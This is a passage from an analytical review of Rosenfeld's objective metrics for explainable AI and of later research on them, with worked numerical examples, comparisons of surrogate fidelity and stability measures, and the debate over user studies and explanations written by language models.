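Rosenfeld suggests that researchers could combine the metrics but gives no formula. The simplest way is to subtract the three penalties from accuracy. D then needs no separate term, because the totals already include the difference in accuracy. The figures below are invented and use a weight of 0.005 for rules and features and 0.05 for instability, with allowances of one rule and seven features.

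| | Transparent tree | Black box with surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| Rules | 5, so −0.020 | 12, so −0.055 |
| Features | 4, so no deduction | 10, so −0.015 |
| Similarity | 0.8, so −0.010 | 0.6, so −0.020 |
| Score | 0.925 | 0.905 |

The tree scores higher, but if the weight for rules falls to 0.001, the black box leads by 0.949 to 0.941. The order changes at a weight of about 0.0021, or roughly two scans in 1,000 per rule. The black box also scores higher if the original weights are kept and the allowance rises from one rule to ten.

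Rosenfeld claims that his metrics "cannot suffer from any confirmation bias" because they don't depend on the task or the method of explanation. This is nearly true of the raw counts. Once people have agreed what a rule is, a seller and a critic will both count 12. But the comparison also needs weights and allowances, and a seller who has already seen the counts can choose them to suit her product, just as she could with δ. Rosenfeld leaves λ to user studies, so any bias in those studies would affect the score. Nogueira and colleagues raise a similar concern about stability: researchers may, perhaps unintentionally, come to favour whichever measure makes their own algorithm look most stable. One software package offered seven measures with no advice on which to use.

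The designer can guard against this by fixing the weights before she sees the results, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with their hypotheses. She can also publish the weight at which the winner changes. A hospital that would accept errors on five more scans in 1,000 to have one fewer rule, and one that would accept three, can then both see that they should choose the tree.

### Short, stable and false

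Well-chosen weights don't help if the explanation is wrong. The table scores the black box on its own accuracy but on the surrogate's rules, features and similarity. XYZ could replace the surrogate with the single rule "no scan shows cancer". That rule uses no features and never changes, so the black box would keep its full 0.995 and score well above the tree. Deducting the share of scans on which the rule and the black box disagree would hardly help, because if only ten scans in 1,000 show cancer, they disagree on about 1%. Shuffling the labels would reveal the problem, because the rule would stay the same.

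These measures would probably not expose the flaw in Rudin's surrogate, which predicts rearrest from race even though the model it imitates never uses race. The surrogate has one rule and one feature, and it may well reappear in every bootstrap sample. It would also change if someone shuffled the labels, since a model trained on random outcomes would have no pattern for race to imitate. An auditor with access to the model could find the flaw by changing only the race in each record and checking that no prediction changes.

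## What later research did with the metrics

Rosenfeld hoped that other researchers would adopt his metrics, but searches of preprint archives, PubMed and the web found no study that computes all four. Papers that cite him tend to mention the metrics in a sentence or two.

Shingjergji, Urlings and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Explainability in Facial Emotion Recognition and Gamification for Data Collection*, call all four metrics suitable for evaluating explainable AI, but evaluate their own explanations with a user study. They built a game in which players imitate the expression in a photograph, and software scores how well their facial movements match. Half of the 36 players also received written advice, such as to raise their eyebrows. Players without advice improved significantly after their first attempt, from an average score of 0.41 to 0.46. Players with advice improved from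 0.40 to 0.44, which was not significant. Three players found the text too long to read in the time they had and asked for only the most important points, which the researchers could not have learned by using R to count the instructions.

### The objection that the metrics only suit rules

*An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (Sovrano and Vitali, 2021) classifies all four metrics as suited to rule-based explanations. *REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* (Sevillano-García, Luengo-Martín and Herrera, 2022) makes the same objection. The objection holds for R, since a saliency map has no rules to count. But Rosenfeld designed F for feature-based explanations, and S works for any explanation researchers can compare across samples. D, as he first defines it, works for both weighted sums and lists of rules.

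Sevillano-García and colleagues wanted measures for programs such as LIME and SHAP, which explain a single prediction by approximating the black box with a weighted sum in the neighbourhood of that case. The simplest of their five measures, local concordance, compares the two models on the case itself:

Local concordance = 1 − |f(x) − g(x)| / C

Here f(x) and g(x) are the probabilities that the black box and the approximation assign to the possible answers, and C is the largest possible distance between them. Suppose XYZ's agent gives a scan a 90% chance of showing cancer and the approximation gives it 60%. They differ by 0.3 on "cancer" and 0.3 on "no cancer", so the distance is 0.6. The largest possible distance is 2, so the concordance is 1 − 0.6/2 = 0.7. Local fidelity averages the same quantity over similar cases, and prescriptivity compares the two models on the nearest case where the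 black box changes its answer. All three metrics directly measure how closely the approximation imitates the black box, as does the disagreement count of Lakkaraju and colleagues.

The other two measures are closer to F and S. Conciseness depends on how many features have a strong influence, so an explanation that names ten features counts as fairly concise if two of them have nearly all the influence. F would count all ten. Robustness measures how much two explanations of the same case differ when the program runs twice, as they can with LIME because it samples similar cases at random.

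Sevillano-García, Luengo and Herrera (2024) repeated the objection about rules in *X-SHIELD*, but added that their five measures cover several important areas that Rosenfeld had considered. They therefore disagree more with his formulas than with his choice of what to measure. They also used explanations to train models, hiding the features that mattered least so that the model had to predict without them. They report that this improved both performance and explainability. That fits Rosenfeld's doubt that designers usually have to trade one for the other, although the models remained black boxes.

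Sovrano and Vitali also grade metrics by three criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: similarity, which they read as how much detail an explanation gives about its subject; exactness, or clarity; and fruitfulness, or usefulness in further explanations. They credit Rosenfeld's metrics with exactness and fruitfulness but not similarity, and credit the measures of Lakkaraju and colleagues, which include fidelity, with all three. The distinction is reasonable because a gap in accuracy reveals little about how the black box behaves.

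### An accuracy gap and fidelity on real data

Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, come closest to testing Rosenfeld's ideas. They cite him for counting rules and features and for emphasising stability. Three of their own measures resemble D and S, though they don't credit him with these. For each black box, they trained a decision tree with three levels as a surrogate and calculated:

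Performance degradation = 2(P_b − P_s) / (P_b + P_s)

Surrogate fidelity = cases with the same prediction / all cases

Surrogate feature stability = average Jaccard similarity between the features of two trees

P_b and P_s are the accuracies of the black box and the surrogate. To measure stability (S), the study kept the black box fixed, refitted the tree to bootstrap samples, and compared each new tree with the original. Rosenfeld doesn't specify whether to retrain the black box on each sample. If it is retrained, S reflects changes in both the model and its explanation.

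Performance degradation is D divided by the average of the two accuracies, so the same drop counts for less when accuracy is high. A drop from 99.5% to 95.5% gives a degradation of 0.041, while a drop from 64% to 60% gives 0.065, even though the first multiplies the number of errors by nine and the second raises it by only about 11%.

Munoz and colleagues applied the measures to four models trained on the Adult dataset, a standard set of American census records for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. In the table below, the surrogate accuracies can be calculated from the two rows above them.

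| | Random forest | XGBoost | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.849 | 0.874 | 0.850 | 0.844 |
| Performance degradation | 0.041 | 0.065 | 0.039 | 0.032 |
| Surrogate accuracy | 0.815 | 0.819 | 0.817 | 0.817 |
| Surrogate fidelity | 0.856 | 0.876 | 0.895 | 0.865 |
| Surrogate feature stability | 0.206 | 0.236 | 0.317 | 0.189 |

(In their prose, they give lower degradations for XGBoost and the random forest, 5.8% and 2.6%, than in their results table.)

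All four surrogates are about 82% accurate, so the degradation, or accuracy gap between a black box and its surrogate, mostly reflects how accurate the black box was to begin with. This makes it a poor stand-in for fidelity. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, has the largest degradation but the second-highest fidelity, while the neural network has the smallest degradation but only the third-highest fidelity.

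If the researchers used the same test cases for accuracy and fidelity, the figures also show which model was right when the two disagreed. In every 1,000 cases, the network and its surrogate disagree on 135, and the network is right in about 81 of these and the surrogate in 54. XGBoost and its surrogate disagree on 124, and XGBoost is right in about 90 and the surrogate in 34. The accuracy gap is smaller for the network because its surrogate is right in more of the cases the network gets wrong, even though it agrees with the network less often than XGBoost's surrogate agrees with XGBoost.

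In a second test, on American crime data, the models predicted a number, so Munoz and colleagues based degradation on the size of the errors and fidelity on how close the surrogate's predictions were to the model's. Their results table gives the neural network a degradation of zero, because its surrogate predicted crime at least as well as it did. (The paper's text instead gives 0.300 and calls it the lowest, although the random forest's was 0.272.) But the surrogate's fidelity was 0.48, the lowest of the four, so on average its prediction and the network's differed by about half of the larger one. The surrogate could therefore reasonably replace the network for predicting crime, but it couldn't explain how the network made its predictions.

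The census results also give different values for Rosenfeld's two definitions of D. XGBoost is 0.055 more accurate than its surrogate, but its D falls to 0.024 if logistic regression counts as the best transparent model. Logistic regression could count as transparent because it is a weighted sum that people can read directly, at least if it has few enough features. The random forest and the neural network are both slightly less accurate than logistic regression, so Rosenfeld would have the designer drop them.

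The combined score can also be roughly estimated. A tree with three levels of questions has at most eight rules and seven features. With the weights and allowances from the invented example in the previous section, the deduction is at most 0.035 for R, zero for F, and between 0.034 and 0.041 for S. If every surrogate has eight rules, the four models rank in order of accuracy, from XGBoost at 0.801 to the neural network at 0.768. Differences in stability change the score by less than 0.007, and differences in fidelity don't affect it.

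As an alternative to counting features, Munoz and colleagues suggest measuring the smallest share of features that accounts for most of the model's total feature importance. In the crime data, 80% of the total importance came from 8.9% of the features in the random forest and 48.5% in the neural network. F would be the same for both models if they received the same inputs.

### Where the metrics fit in later classifications

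Other researchers have since collected hundreds of ways to evaluate explanations. Nauta and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers and found that one in three relied only on anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples the researchers chose, while one in five tested with users. More of these papers lacked any systematic test than ran a badly designed user study.

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) sorts the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups and organises the groups by seven qualities an explanation should have: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. R and F clearly belong under parsimony.

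S is harder to place. *T-Explainer* (2024), which uses similar categories, counts stability under slight changes to the input as continuity, and stability when the program runs again on the same input as consistency. A bootstrap tests neither, because it changes the cases from which the researcher builds the explanation. For example, an explanation of one patient's scan might stay the same after a little added noise or a second run of the program, but change completely if the engineer trained the surrogate on a different sample of patients, and S would detect only this last kind of instability.

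D is closest to fidelity, but only if the designer compares the black box with its surrogate. Even then, it measures accuracy rather than agreement. Predictive accuracy is a property of the model and isn't one of the seven qualities. Dembinsky and colleagues also exclude models that people can read directly, so their scheme doesn't cover Rosenfeld's other version of D, which compares the black box with the best transparent model.

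These similarities don't show that Rosenfeld influenced the field. He acknowledges that elements of his metrics appear in earlier papers, and *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists the number of rules and the number of input features among existing metrics. *CGXplain* (2023) counts more carefully than he does, adding up the terms in all the rules so that packing several conditions into one long rule doesn't improve the score. It also sets a stricter standard for stability, under which the program should produce identical rules whatever random seed it uses.

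*A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods* comes close to the kind of comparison Rosenfeld had in mind. It applies eight measures to the rules that five programs extracted from neural networks on 15 datasets. The measures include the number of rules, their average length, their fidelity to the network and their robustness to noise added to the inputs. No program was best overall.

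### The dispute over user studies

Rosenfeld put "gold-standard" in quotation marks when he used the term for user studies, but Dembinsky and colleagues use it without the marks. They reason that because explanations are meant to help people, testing them on people remains the best way to find out whether they help.

Dembinsky and colleagues want to test comprehensibility with people but faithfulness with automatic metrics, because people can't tell by looking at an explanation whether it is faithful. Suppose a heatmap for a picture of a bird highlights the background. The model may depend on the background, or the model may be sound and the map wrong, and a viewer can't tell which. Their approach is a problem for R and F, which measure comprehensibility automatically even though only people can confirm it.

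Dembinsky and colleagues share Rosenfeld's concern about confirmation bias, especially when developers evaluate their own systems. They cite Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) and Lipton (2018) in support. Rosenfeld's bibliography includes both papers, but he doesn't cite either on this point.

*XRL-Bench* (2024) is closer to Rosenfeld's position. It compares explanations of reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error, and warns that relying heavily on human judgement can reward persuasive explanations, because people tend to favour simple ones. Its own tests focus on fidelity and stability. The warning also applies to R and F, because if people already overrate simple explanations, metrics that reward simplicity could reinforce the bias.

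Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, agree that subjective ratings are not enough, but they would keep human participants and measure their behaviour. They want researchers to set clear goals for the system, its audience and its explanations, then test whether the explanations change what people do. For example, XYZ could count how often radiologists correctly overrule the agent instead of asking whether they like its explanations. Rosenfeld's objective metrics need no human participants, whereas Gyevnar and Towers only require that a metric not depend on participants' opinions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had already taken this approach, recording how closely people followed a model's price predictions.

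In *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability*, Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2021) concluded that, to meet the requirements of the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, a metric should help people assess risks, work for every kind of model, adapt to different users' goals, and be accessible and reproducible. Tests with people can cover any model and goal, but they are expensive and hard to reproduce. Metrics that treat an explanation as a description of causes and effects can be cheaper to apply, but may not work for every model or goal. Sovrano and Vitali place Rosenfeld's metrics in this second category, whereas Rosenfeld says the metrics don't depend on the task or the method of explanation.

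Reusable experiments could make user studies cheaper and easier to compare. Researchers discussed them at a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. According to the seminar report by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, *Explainability in Focus*, the group also saw a need for standard metrics and wanted to balance technical rigour with attention to users. Reusing experiments might also reduce the bias that worries Rosenfeld, since researchers who adopt someone else's design have less freedom to tailor it to their own method.

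### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary prose, where it is hard to say what counts as a rule or a feature. If XYZ's agent wrote that a mass had irregular edges and had grown since March, one reader might count one rule and another might count two. Even if they agreed, they would only be counting what the text mentions, and the agent may not have used the edges at all. S is also hard to apply, because retraining a large language model on many bootstrap samples would take a great deal of computation, and two paraphrases of the same reason may share so few words that their Jaccard similarity is low.

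*From "Thinking" to "Justifying"* (2026) offers six measures for written explanations of yes-or-no answers. They use pattern matching instead of a second language model, so the same text always gets the same score. One measure gives an explanation 1 if the answer appears in both its first and last 200 characters, 0.5 if it appears in only one of them, and 0 if it appears in neither. An explanation can therefore score 1 on this measure even if its reasoning is irrelevant to the answer. The paper acknowledges that its measures assess structure, not correctness, and offers them as an aid to expert reviewers.

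Sovrano and Vitali had earlier tried to score the content of written explanations. Their program breaks a text into small pieces, uses a language model to estimate how well these answer basic questions, such as why, how and when, about a list of topics, and averages the results. On the topic of heart disease, a sentence explaining that angina occurs when part of the heart doesn't get enough oxygen scores 0.57 for "why" and "how" and zero for "who" and "when", with an average of 0.29. A sentence about having an article accepted by a journal scores zero. Although the score needs no human participants, they used studies with more than 190 people to check that it tracked how well texts explained things. But the method doesn't check whether the text is true. The false claim that angina occurs when part of the heart gets too much oxygen would probably score about as well, because it is just as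 relevant to the question.
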